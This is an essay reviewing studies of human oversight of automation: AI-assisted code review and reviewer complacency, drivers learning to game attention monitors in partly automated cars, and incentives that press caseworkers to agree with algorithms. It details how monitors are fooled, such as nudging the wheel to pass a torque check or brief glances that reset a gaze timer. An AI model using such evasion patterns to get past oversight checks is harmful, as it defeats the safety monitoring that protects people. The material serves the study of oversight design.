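In a later study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025), 20 engineers submitted code they had written, which two or three other participants usually reviewed. The researchers then interviewed each engineer about those reviews and one by ChatGPT. Criticism from people provoked stronger feelings than criticism from ChatGPT. Some engineers told themselves that it was meant to help or talked it over with the reviewer, while others avoided it or became defensive. ChatGPT's polite comments caused much less of this, as would be expected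 if engineers worry less about how they look to an AI. But its comments were long and often missed the context, so they took more mental effort to understand. Fifteen of the engineers returned for a second round, in which ChatGPT was instructed to suit their preferences better. They found short, clearly structured comments easier to process and seemed more willing to adopt them.

Less embarrassment makes criticism easier to take, but it can also weaken one of the reasons engineers gave for writing good code, which was to avoid embarrassment.

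For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Of the survey respondents, 31% agreed that code authors took comments less personally than before AI helped write code, and 12% disagreed. But 49% said it had become more common for code authors to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee described asking authors about their choices and hearing, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

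That answer comes from using AI to write code, not to review it. Still, on a team that uses AI for both, an author could be unable to explain the code and never have to explain it to the reviewer. Some reviewers are trying to make a person responsible for the code again. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written pull requests, about 60% of respondents described safeguards they wanted in place before reviewing, such as a human's reasons, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner.

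### What authors do with AI comments

The home-appliance maker Beko gave 238 software practitioners access to an AI reviewer built on GPT-4. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) analysed 4,335 pull requests from the three projects that had used the tool longest, including 1,568 submitted after it was introduced. The company eventually required developers to label what they had done about each comment on their pull requests. They marked 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments as "resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion. The share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

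The pull request authors chose those labels themselves. They had to deal with every comment before finishing a pull request, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen "resolved" when another label was correct. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that applying an edit, closing a discussion and fixing the underlying problem are three different things. Even if every label was right, 73.8% is the share of the AI's comments that authors accepted, and it doesn't measure the share of mistakes that the AI found.

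Developers on open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, seem much less receptive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 such projects. Developers adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. The study counted only suggested code that ended up in the software, a stricter test than Beko's labels, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing. The AI suggestions that developers adopted were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity, so adopting them did not always improve the code.

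Whether developers act on a comment depends partly on how the tool presents it. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, collected more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included a snippet of code or came from a tool that comments on specific blocks of code. Comments that a developer had requested led to changes more often than automatic ones. This would fit the autonomy theory, since developers request reviews for their own use. But they probably request them when they already intend to make changes, which could also explain the difference. One tool produced 88% of the comments, so its peculiarities strongly affect the results.

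At Beko, the effects on the pace of work and on human reviewers varied so much between projects that the averages are nearly useless.

| | Mean time to close a pull request, before | After | Human comments per pull request, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
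| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Human reviewers commented twice as often in the first project and almost stopped commenting in the second, though the overall drop in human comments was not statistically significant. Cihan and colleagues suggest that pull requests took longer because authors had more comments to deal with. The AI left 3.65 comments per pull request, more than ten times as many as the human reviewers.

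In the second project, pull requests closed in half the time while human comments fell by 78%. The AI may have caught the routine problems and left people little to add, or reviewers may have stopped looking for problems. One developer worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Of the 22 practitioners who answered a survey about the tool, 14 thought it had slightly improved code quality, but the study had no independent measure of quality. It also compared each project only with its own past, so holidays, deadlines or a change in the kind of work could have caused some of the changes.

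### Where reviewers look

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers miss problems when they have an AI review in front of them. So that they would know what there was to find, the researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from misleading documentation to faulty logic. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started without an earlier review, and a third started from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as the work of an AI.

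Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who started from nothing. GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% on average, so the people added little. As a rough guide, suppose that a person finds half of the problems and an AI finds 42%, each without seeing the other's work. If their successes are unrelated, together they should find

1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 71%.

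The actual figure could be lower than 71% because people and AI spot the same easy problems. But the reviewers also changed where they looked. Those working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those given GPT-4's review commented on only 371, although the average review covered about as many lines in both groups. Reviewers who had the AI's review tended to comment on the same places. If a team assigns two people to review an important change, they are more likely to miss the same mistakes when both start from the same AI review than when they read the change separately.

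The reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. They do not seem to have accepted the comments uncritically, though automation bias is possible. They took as long as people working alone, even when the review they received was complete, because they checked the comments against the code. Their final reviews were longer and listed more issues, but the additional issues were mostly minor. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

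GPT-4 is now an old model, and following a better one would do less harm. In the best case, where people received a complete review, they usually reported every planted problem. Their narrower search would then do harm only when the AI missed something. That should happen less often with a better model, but the problems it misses may also be harder for a person to notice.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human has finished, but developers may not like that. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar try two versions of an assistant. One began with an AI summary and points of concern. The other only answered questions, partly so that its hints would not distract developers from the rest of the code. Developers generally preferred the first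 version, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Those are also the changes where they would be least able to notice what the AI had missed.

### A million pull requests

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. It divides each project's history into three periods. In the first, no generative AI took part in reviews. The second began when a language model first commented on a pull request, and the third when an AI agent did. Agents can also look up other parts of the project and run tools to check their findings.

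AI involvement grew gradually in 46% of the projects. Another 32% made little use of language models but adopted agents quickly. Reviews in both groups became faster in the agent period. The remaining 22% used language models heavily from the start, and their reviews did not become significantly faster.

The speed gains are hard to interpret because the measure is days from submission to decision per thousand lines changed. A 500-line change that takes two days scores four. If an AI coding tool pads the same change to 1,000 lines and the decision still takes two days, the score falls to two and the review appears twice as fast. Zhong and colleagues found that reviews involving agents were often associated with larger changes in these two groups, so some of the improvement may come from the added lines rather than from faster decisions.

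The study's measure of quality has a similar problem. It counts warning signs, such as a missing description or a decision that takes more than two days. Depending on the period and type of project, 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those involving AI. But the gap came mainly from one sign, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Because the rule counts AI accounts as reviewers, a project that has an AI comment on everything will trigger the warning even if its human reviewers are as varied as before. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that AI made reviews worse, and none that it improved them.

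In the two fastest kinds of review involving agents, the agent took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of pull requests. It posted a summary of the change, and a person responded with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project accepted the change. The reviewer may have read the change carefully, but approved a fix for a bug they had been unable to reproduce.

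### More code arrived at the same time

Teams adopted AI review while AI was also writing a growing share of their code. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests has less time for each, so either change could explain shorter human reviews.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured code volume and human review comments in open-source AI research projects. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. At those rates, a contributor who submits 2.83 times as much code would receive roughly 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before, if people still review the same share of the code. In that case, comments per line fell only because the amount of code grew, and reviewers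 have not cut back.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* is the best attempt to isolate the effect of AI review. It compares how projects changed after adopting GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, launched in February 2025, with how other projects changed over the same period, which removes trends that affected all projects. Adoption led to a sharp rise in pull requests and in maintainers' workload. People later submitted fewer and smaller changes, while submissions from automated accounts stayed high. Reviews of people's changes became faster, while reviews of automated changes became slower.

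The researchers had expected more submissions, because instant feedback and less fear of being judged make contributing easier. If they are right, AI review causes part of the increase in submissions that it is meant to control. Although GitHub chose the launch date, each project chose whether to adopt the tool, and those that did may also have been encouraging AI coding or preparing for an increase they already expected. The automated accounts were mostly older programs that follow fixed rules. AI agents with their own accounts submitted only 1.7% of pull requests, but many people may have submitted AI-written code under their own names.

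Reviewers may also change how they review as they get used to AI-written code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests by AI coding agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined, so these reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers checked less carefully over time, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code had improved and needed fewer comments.

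*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite trend. The share of merged AI-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. Both findings could be true if more pull requests get a human review while each review becomes more superficial. But the paper also shows that such trends depend on how researchers define independent review. A developer who tells an agent to write code and then checks it could count as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. That choice determines whether AI-written code appears to get more or less independent review than human-written code.

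Developers' accounts suggest that volume matters a great deal. In the summer 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Asked whether they had shifted towards questions of design and purpose, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed. They shifted partly because AI handled the small problems and partly because they had no time for them. One interviewee said that code authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

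Most respondents who used AI for reviewing thought it made their reviews better and faster, but they found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than non-users did. One interviewee had built a review agent because the workload had become unmanageable, so the difference probably doesn't mean that the tools slow people down. Still, the tools had not removed the problem. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and the people most frustrated with review may have been more likely to respond.

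A company could separate these causes by giving all teams the same coding tools and randomly choosing which ones get an AI reviewer. Some of the chosen teams would see the AI's comments immediately, and others only after a person had submitted a review. Comparing these two groups would show whether seeing the AI's comments first narrows people's attention in real work. The company could also plant a few mistakes to measure what each team misses, then remove them before release.

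### Escaped defects and reviewers' skill

Only one of these studies comes close to measuring the most important outcome, which is how many defects get past review and reach users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, AI soon reviewed more of the pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and neither did fixes after merging.

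The steady share of undone changes is the strongest evidence that more superficial human review did no immediate harm, perhaps because the AI caught what people no longer looked for. But if developers undo the same share of twice as many changes, twice as many bad changes have got through. The measure also misses problems that nobody has noticed, such as a security hole that can sit in a program for years before anyone exploits it, and it counts a serious defect the same as a misplaced button. A better study would follow merged changes for a year or more and record how serious each defect was and whether a person, an AI or both had reviewed the code.

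Reviewers' skill is even harder to measure. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, more than 95% of the AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand changes and shared knowledge, which is how review trains both the reviewer and the person who wrote the code. That training seems to be weakening. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that review felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said it had become less valuable for learning new ways to code. One reviewer quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* had stopped writing long educational comments on pull requests that looked like unedited AI output.

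Reviewers may learn as much from the AI's comments as they used to from colleagues, but they may also lose the ability to find mistakes without help. None of these studies tested reviewers without the AI after months of using it. The question is most pressing for newcomers, yet little is known about people who never learned to review without AI, because only 8% of those surveyed by Newman and colleagues had done all their reviewing since AI began to write code. A company could introduce AI review to its teams in random order and give everyone the same short test, with planted defects and no AI, before the rollout and again a year later. If the teams that had used AI longest found fewer of the defects, their reviewers would be losing the skill they need when the AI is wrong.

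## Road studies of drivers monitored while they supervise automation

A driver supervising a partly automated car (Level 2 automation) may have only seconds to correct a mistake, whereas a code reviewer can often fix a missed one the next day. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, so the car also monitors the driver. These drivers are probably the most closely observed overseers of any automated system, and researchers have put extra cameras in some cars to study how they adapt to this monitoring.

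### How a car checks its driver

A sensor repeatedly measures some sign of the driver's attention, and software compares it with a rule. If the driver breaks the rule, the car gives a reminder, and if the driver doesn't respond, the reminders become harder to ignore. As a last resort, many cars slow down, and some lock the driver out of the automation.

Older systems use a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel but not where the driver is looking. A driver who nudges the wheel while reading a text message therefore passes the check, and one who watches the road with a hand resting lightly on the wheel may fail it. Newer systems use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. Because software has to interpret the images, these systems are much more clearly AI monitoring than torque sensors.

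*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in a 2020 Tesla with a torque sensor. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes them in a 2022 Ford with a camera.

| Step | Tesla Autopilot | Ford BlueCruise, hands-free mode |
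|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Torque sensor in the wheel | Camera that tracks eyes and head |
| First reminder | Silent message and flashing blue light | Message after 5 seconds of looking away, usually with a chime |
| Escalation | Red icon with one tone, then two | Continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel |
| Last resort | Car slows down, and Autopilot stays off for the rest of the drive | Car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop |

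### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and her co-authors, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 people who borrowed a Tesla for a month and had never used partial automation before. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. All but 72 of the warnings ended at the silent first stage. Sixteen warnings escalated to a lockout, and 12 of those involved the same driver.

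From the first week to the fourth, first-stage reminders rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers seem to have learned how long they could let go of the wheel and what would stop a warning before it escalated, since both figures should have fallen if they had learned to keep their hands on the wheel and steer. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that people who are taught that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

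Warnings to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose by much more than the 26% overall increase. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings, so an insensitive sensor caused most of them. By the fourth week, that share had dropped to 43%. By a rough calculation, warnings per 1,000 miles rose from about 52 to 189 for drivers with both hands off the wheel and fell from about 210 to 142 for drivers who were touching it.

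Drivers with their hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back after a warning, in both the first and fourth weeks. But by the fourth week, they let go again about a second sooner after the warning ended than they had at the start. Around first-stage reminders, they also spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking away from the road and the car's central display, and 9 points more on activities unrelated to driving.

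The reminder itself also took drivers' eyes off the road. While it was showing on the central display, the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, then recovered to 74% afterwards. The reminder drew their eyes to the display about 300 times per 1,000 miles, though a single three-second reminder may do little harm.

Mueller and colleagues coded behaviour only during the warnings and for ten seconds before and after them, so the study cannot show whether drivers paid less attention over whole trips. Sunglasses, darkness and other problems left about a third of the first-stage reminders without usable data on where drivers looked. The drivers were new to both the car and Autopilot, and 12 of the 14 were men. Most importantly, nobody drove with the reminders turned off. Without them, drivers might have let go of the wheel for much longer, in which case the monitoring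 helped even though drivers learned to get around it.

### Distraction in the Volvo study

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared automated with manual driving. The researchers lent 29 people Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks and used video to measure how often they did something else with their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or using the car's controls. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time that each group spent on these activities.

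| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers, before the updates) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers, after one update) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers, after both updates) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Only drivers in group C were distracted more than 30% of the time, the figure that news coverage of this study often focused on. It includes time spent just holding a phone. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers typed on a phone or otherwise manipulated it less than 1% of the time.

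For the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than with it off, perhaps because they didn't trust it yet. Later they were more distracted with it on, so a two-week trial would have made Pilot Assist look safe. But the later figures come from only about 1.6 hours of automated driving across both groups, and the difference from manual driving was not statistically significant in group A.

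The second update had added reminders that escalated in colour and sound, so Group C, the most distracted group, also had the strongest warnings. The warnings may not have failed, because Group C also did more highway driving and its training had stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. Because Pilot Assist always came with monitoring, the study measures what happens when people go from driving to supervising, but it can't show what they would have done without monitoring.

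### Cameras and a timer that resets

Camera systems are much harder to fool by nudging the steering wheel. For its *Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2022), the American motoring organisation AAA had testers text, read and watch videos in four cars on a highway. AAA reported that when a tester looked down at the centre console with both hands off the wheel, camera systems warned them 51 seconds sooner than steering-wheel systems. The camera systems allowed 2.25 minutes of distraction in a ten-minute drive, while the steering-wheel systems allowed up to 5.65 minutes without a break.

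AAA's testers pretended to be distracted, so the tests measured how well the sensors worked, not how drivers adapt to them over months. Two fatal crashes in 2024 show some of what a camera can miss. In both, a Ford in hands-free mode hit stationary cars on a highway at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

In San Antonio, the driver was looking back and forth between the road and the car's central screen, probably to follow directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It gave a warning only after a driver had looked away for five unbroken seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road normally reset the timer.

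Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds without getting a warning. This driver would be watching the road 4% of the time. At the San Antonio driver's speed of 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres between glances.

The camera had measured the driver's glances well enough for investigators to reconstruct them, so the flaw was more in the rule than in the camera. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets a stricter rule for its top ratings. The car must respond when the driver looks away for more than three seconds at once, or when shorter looks away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, well over the ten-second limit. But he had already received warnings 29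 and 8 seconds before the crash, so it is uncertain whether an additional warning would have saved the other driver's life.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. She was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone look at a phone in that position in a car of the same model, the system consistently classified the person as looking at the road. The driver had also been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so better monitoring of her gaze might not have prevented the crash.

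Crash investigations cannot show how often cameras prevent crashes, because there is no crash when a driver looks up in time. The NTSB still considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone.

### Looking without taking over

Even a perfect camera would measure only where drivers' eyes point, so it would miss a driver who sees a hazard and does nothing about it. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which drivers noticed a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it.

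Researchers can measure what drivers take in as well as where they look. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, tracked people's eyes in a simulator, then gave them a surprise test on which roadside billboards they had passed. A carmaker could use a similar test to find out whether a stricter camera makes drivers notice more or only makes them keep their heads up.

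In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people with more trust in the automation monitored it less attentively. This is a problem for manufacturers because every uneventful trip gives drivers another reason to trust the car.

Overseers should ultimately be judged by whether they take over when needed. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites research in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers. This is good evidence that well-designed alerts help, but a driver who responds to an alert may not have been watching beforehand. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* distinguishes between limits, where the car asks the driver to take over, and silent failures, where it gives no warning and still appears to be working. Both Ford crashes were silent failures. Only silent failures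 show whether monitoring had kept the driver ready, and they are the hardest to study safely outside a simulator.

Crash statistics do not settle how monitoring affects drivers either. Using data mainly from BMW and Nissan vehicles, IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The vehicles were between five and 11 years old, according to *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes*, and newer systems may do better. The finding also concerns the automation, not the monitoring. In trucking, where employers install driver-facing cameras, an industry research institute was still recruiting fleets in June 2026 to study how the cameras affect safety, according to *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* (Lockridge, 2026).

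### The case for better monitoring

The Autopilot study contains some of the best evidence that monitoring can work. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the driver who had 12 of them responded faster as the month went on. Principal-agent theory would predict this, because losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip is a real penalty, while a silent icon has almost no consequence. Because so many of the lockouts came from one person, this evidence only weakly supports a general rule, but it does suggest that lockouts can influence drivers who ignore all milder warnings.

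The same study shows that drivers learn a system's rules within weeks, so they might learn a better rule as quickly as they learned a bad one. A driver who has to look at the road for two full seconds to reset a timer can still do so without paying attention, but has a far better chance of noticing a stopped car than one who looks for 0.2 seconds.

Drivers also seem to accept cameras more readily than many workers accept AI scoring. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports high acceptance of a camera that warns distracted or drowsy drivers. According to Automotive Dive, only 4% of the drivers said they had turned it off, mostly because it was annoying and gave too many alerts. This fits the autonomy theory, since the warnings are for the driver's benefit. Truckers might be less accepting of a camera if their employer receives the footage.

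Another approach is to give drivers more to do. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering within the lane (shared steering), while others switch the steering assistance off when the driver tries. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), 1,260 owners watched videos of a car passing a pickup truck and trailer that were touching the lane line or weaving. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are survey answers, and people who choose a Ford or Nissan may differ from those who choose a Tesla. The Fords in the two fatal crashes allowed shared steering, but neither driver was using it.

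### Stricter rules in Europe, looser ones at Tesla

The European Union has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, though the NTSB recommended one in March 2026. The NTSB also asked Ford to make its system add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight. CBT News reported that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

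Tesla's cars now watch drivers with a cabin camera, and Tesla can suspend a driver's use of Full Self-Driving, its most advanced driver assistance, after five attention violations, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). But in December 2025, when a user asked whether drivers could text with a new version of the software, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts called this illegal, and the law still holds the driver responsible.

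Demanding less attention on an easy road would make sense if the car could always detect when the road had stopped being easy. The Ford in San Antonio's software had not detected a hazard, so the car did not brake. In a car in that position, nothing would have triggered a warning to stop texting either.

### From the car to the screen

Like these drivers, someone who approves an AI system's decisions at a desk has to stay alert even though the system is usually right. Software that checks this person's attention by counting mouse movements or minutes spent on a page would probably fail much as the torque sensor did, because people would learn how to pass the check and their records would improve faster than their attention. The Volvo results suggest that an employer should not judge an oversight arrangement by its first two weeks, when people are still wary of the automation. The Tesla reminders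 suggest that any prompt should appear next to the thing the person is supposed to check.

Office reviewers have more time to act than drivers supervising automation. They can usually pause a case, reopen it or ask a colleague, so it matters much less where they are looking at any moment. Employers can also test reviewers by inserting cases with known errors, as Duolingo did with its fake alerts, whereas carmakers can't test drivers by leaving a stationary car on a motorway. The best measure of a reviewer's work is therefore how many errors they catch, and eye tracking would be a poor substitute.

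Many drivers stop paying attention even though they risk their own lives. Desk reviewers whose mistakes harm strangers have less of a natural incentive to stay alert, so they may be more tempted to let the machine decide. But usually only the people in the car know about a driver's reminders, while a reviewer's disagreements with an AI may be reported to a manager. These road studies did not test how such reporting affects judgement.

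## Human reviewers whose decisions are checked against the AI they oversee

When a caseworker or radiologist overrides an AI, the system usually records the disagreement, and a manager may ask for a reason. Agreeing attracts less attention, and if the AI was wrong, the mistake may go unnoticed until a client appeals or a patient gets sicker. This gives reviewers a reason to agree with an AI they distrust.

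### What an override costs the reviewer

The following example uses invented numbers. A reviewer thinks that an AI's recommendation is wrong with probability q. A needless override costs the reviewer 2 units, perhaps in the form of an awkward talk with a manager. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs 10 units, but only if someone discovers the error, which happens with probability d. Overriding therefore has an expected cost of 2(1 − q), and accepting has an expected cost of 10dq. Overriding pays when

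q > 2/(2 + 10d).

If every AI error is discovered, d is 1 and the reviewer should override whenever q, the probability that the AI is wrong, is above 1/6. If only 10% of errors are discovered, the threshold rises to 2/3, so a reviewer who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong would let its recommendation stand.

Paperwork raises the threshold further. Suppose every override, right or wrong, also requires a written explanation that leaves the reviewer 1 unit worse off. The threshold becomes 3/(2 + 10d), which equals 1 when people discover 10% of errors. Even a reviewer who is certain the AI is wrong then gains nothing by overriding it.

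The table applies these thresholds to 1,000 recommendations. The reviewer correctly judges that 800 of them have a 2% chance of being wrong, 150 have a 30% chance and 50 have an 80% chance. The last column counts 2 units of harm for each needless override and 10 for each accepted error, whether or not anyone discovers it.

| | Overrides | Needless overrides | AI errors accepted | Cost to reviewer | Harm |
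|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors discovered | 200 | 115 | 16 | 390 | 390 |
| 10% discovered | 50 | 10 | 61 | 81 | 630 |
| 10% discovered, and overrides need an explanation | 0 | 0 | 101 | 101 | 1,010 |

The reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in all three rows, and only the criterion changes. A manager who knew only how the overrides had turned out would probably prefer the second row to the first, because the reviewer agrees with the AI 95% of the time instead of 80%, and 80% of the overrides are justified instead of 43%. But harm is more than 60% higher in the second row.

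Reviewers may also care about the people affected. If accepting an error also caused this reviewer 4 units of guilt, whether or not the error was discovered, the threshold with 10% discovery would fall from 67% to 29%. Conscience can therefore offset much of the incentive, but it probably has less influence on reviewers who never meet the people they decide about.

### Targets for staying close to a prediction

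NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, managed nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public health insurance for older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and estimated how long the patient would need to stay. Case managers ran the algorithm and then either pressed for more days or recommended that payment stop. A company physician made the final decision.

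Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for these case managers. In 2022, their patients' stays had to be within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the company narrowed this to less than 1%. It added up the days across patients, so a longer stay for one patient could be offset by a shorter stay for another.

The 1% target left little room for exceptions. One case manager had 27 patients on the list, and the algorithm had predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If it had predicted the same for all 27, their stays would have totaled 459 days, and the target would have allowed fewer than five extra days for the whole group. An association of nursing homes told the Senate about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the 13.2-day stay the algorithm had predicted. Covering 16 extra days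 for one patient would have used more than three times the group's allowance, unless other patients left early.

According to the 2023 document, the total included patients who left early because they had gone back to hospital or chosen to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention these short stays, so comparing the two percentages may overstate how much the target tightened. Including them also meant that a case manager's figures could improve when a patient became ill enough to return to hospital.

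Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Others said managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly tried to extend care needed retraining.

Patients' appeals could have alerted the company to the algorithm's mistakes. But the former employees said that when a patient appealed, supervisors asked what the case manager could have done differently to get the patient out on the predicted date. If so, case managers who had doubted a prediction got no credit even when it was found to be wrong.

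UnitedHealth rejected this account, saying that NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so, and that medical directors made adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that it did not apply to any individual patient's care, and that supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed it. Another spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

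Even if the company never applied the target to an individual patient, a case manager could meet it only through decisions about individual patients. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that it changed decisions is weaker because it comes from a handful of former employees, who may have been unhappier than those who stayed. Some of these former employees found the predictions useful and objected only to how managers used them. One internal presentation showed a group of case managers meeting the target early in 2023 and exceeding it by the summer, so the target did not make them follow the algorithm completely.

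Figures on denials cannot show what effect the 1% target had. A Senate report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Healthcare Dive. That rise came before the target, and the report covered requests to approve care in advance, while the target concerned how long approved care lasted.

A lawsuit by patients' families may produce better evidence. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend such care (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026). The records go back to November 2017, and UnitedHealth says it started using nH Predict in July 2019, so they could show whether the company began to treat staff differently once it had an algorithm to compare them with.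 UnitedHealth argues that the families start from a "faulty premise" because it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. The court has not yet ruled on that.

### A reason for rejecting but not for accepting

The Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. It searches immigration records and recommends which case an official should act on next, and the official accepts or rejects the recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International studied documents the Home Office had disclosed about the tool and found that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and a backlog will be tempted to approve recommendations without thinking.

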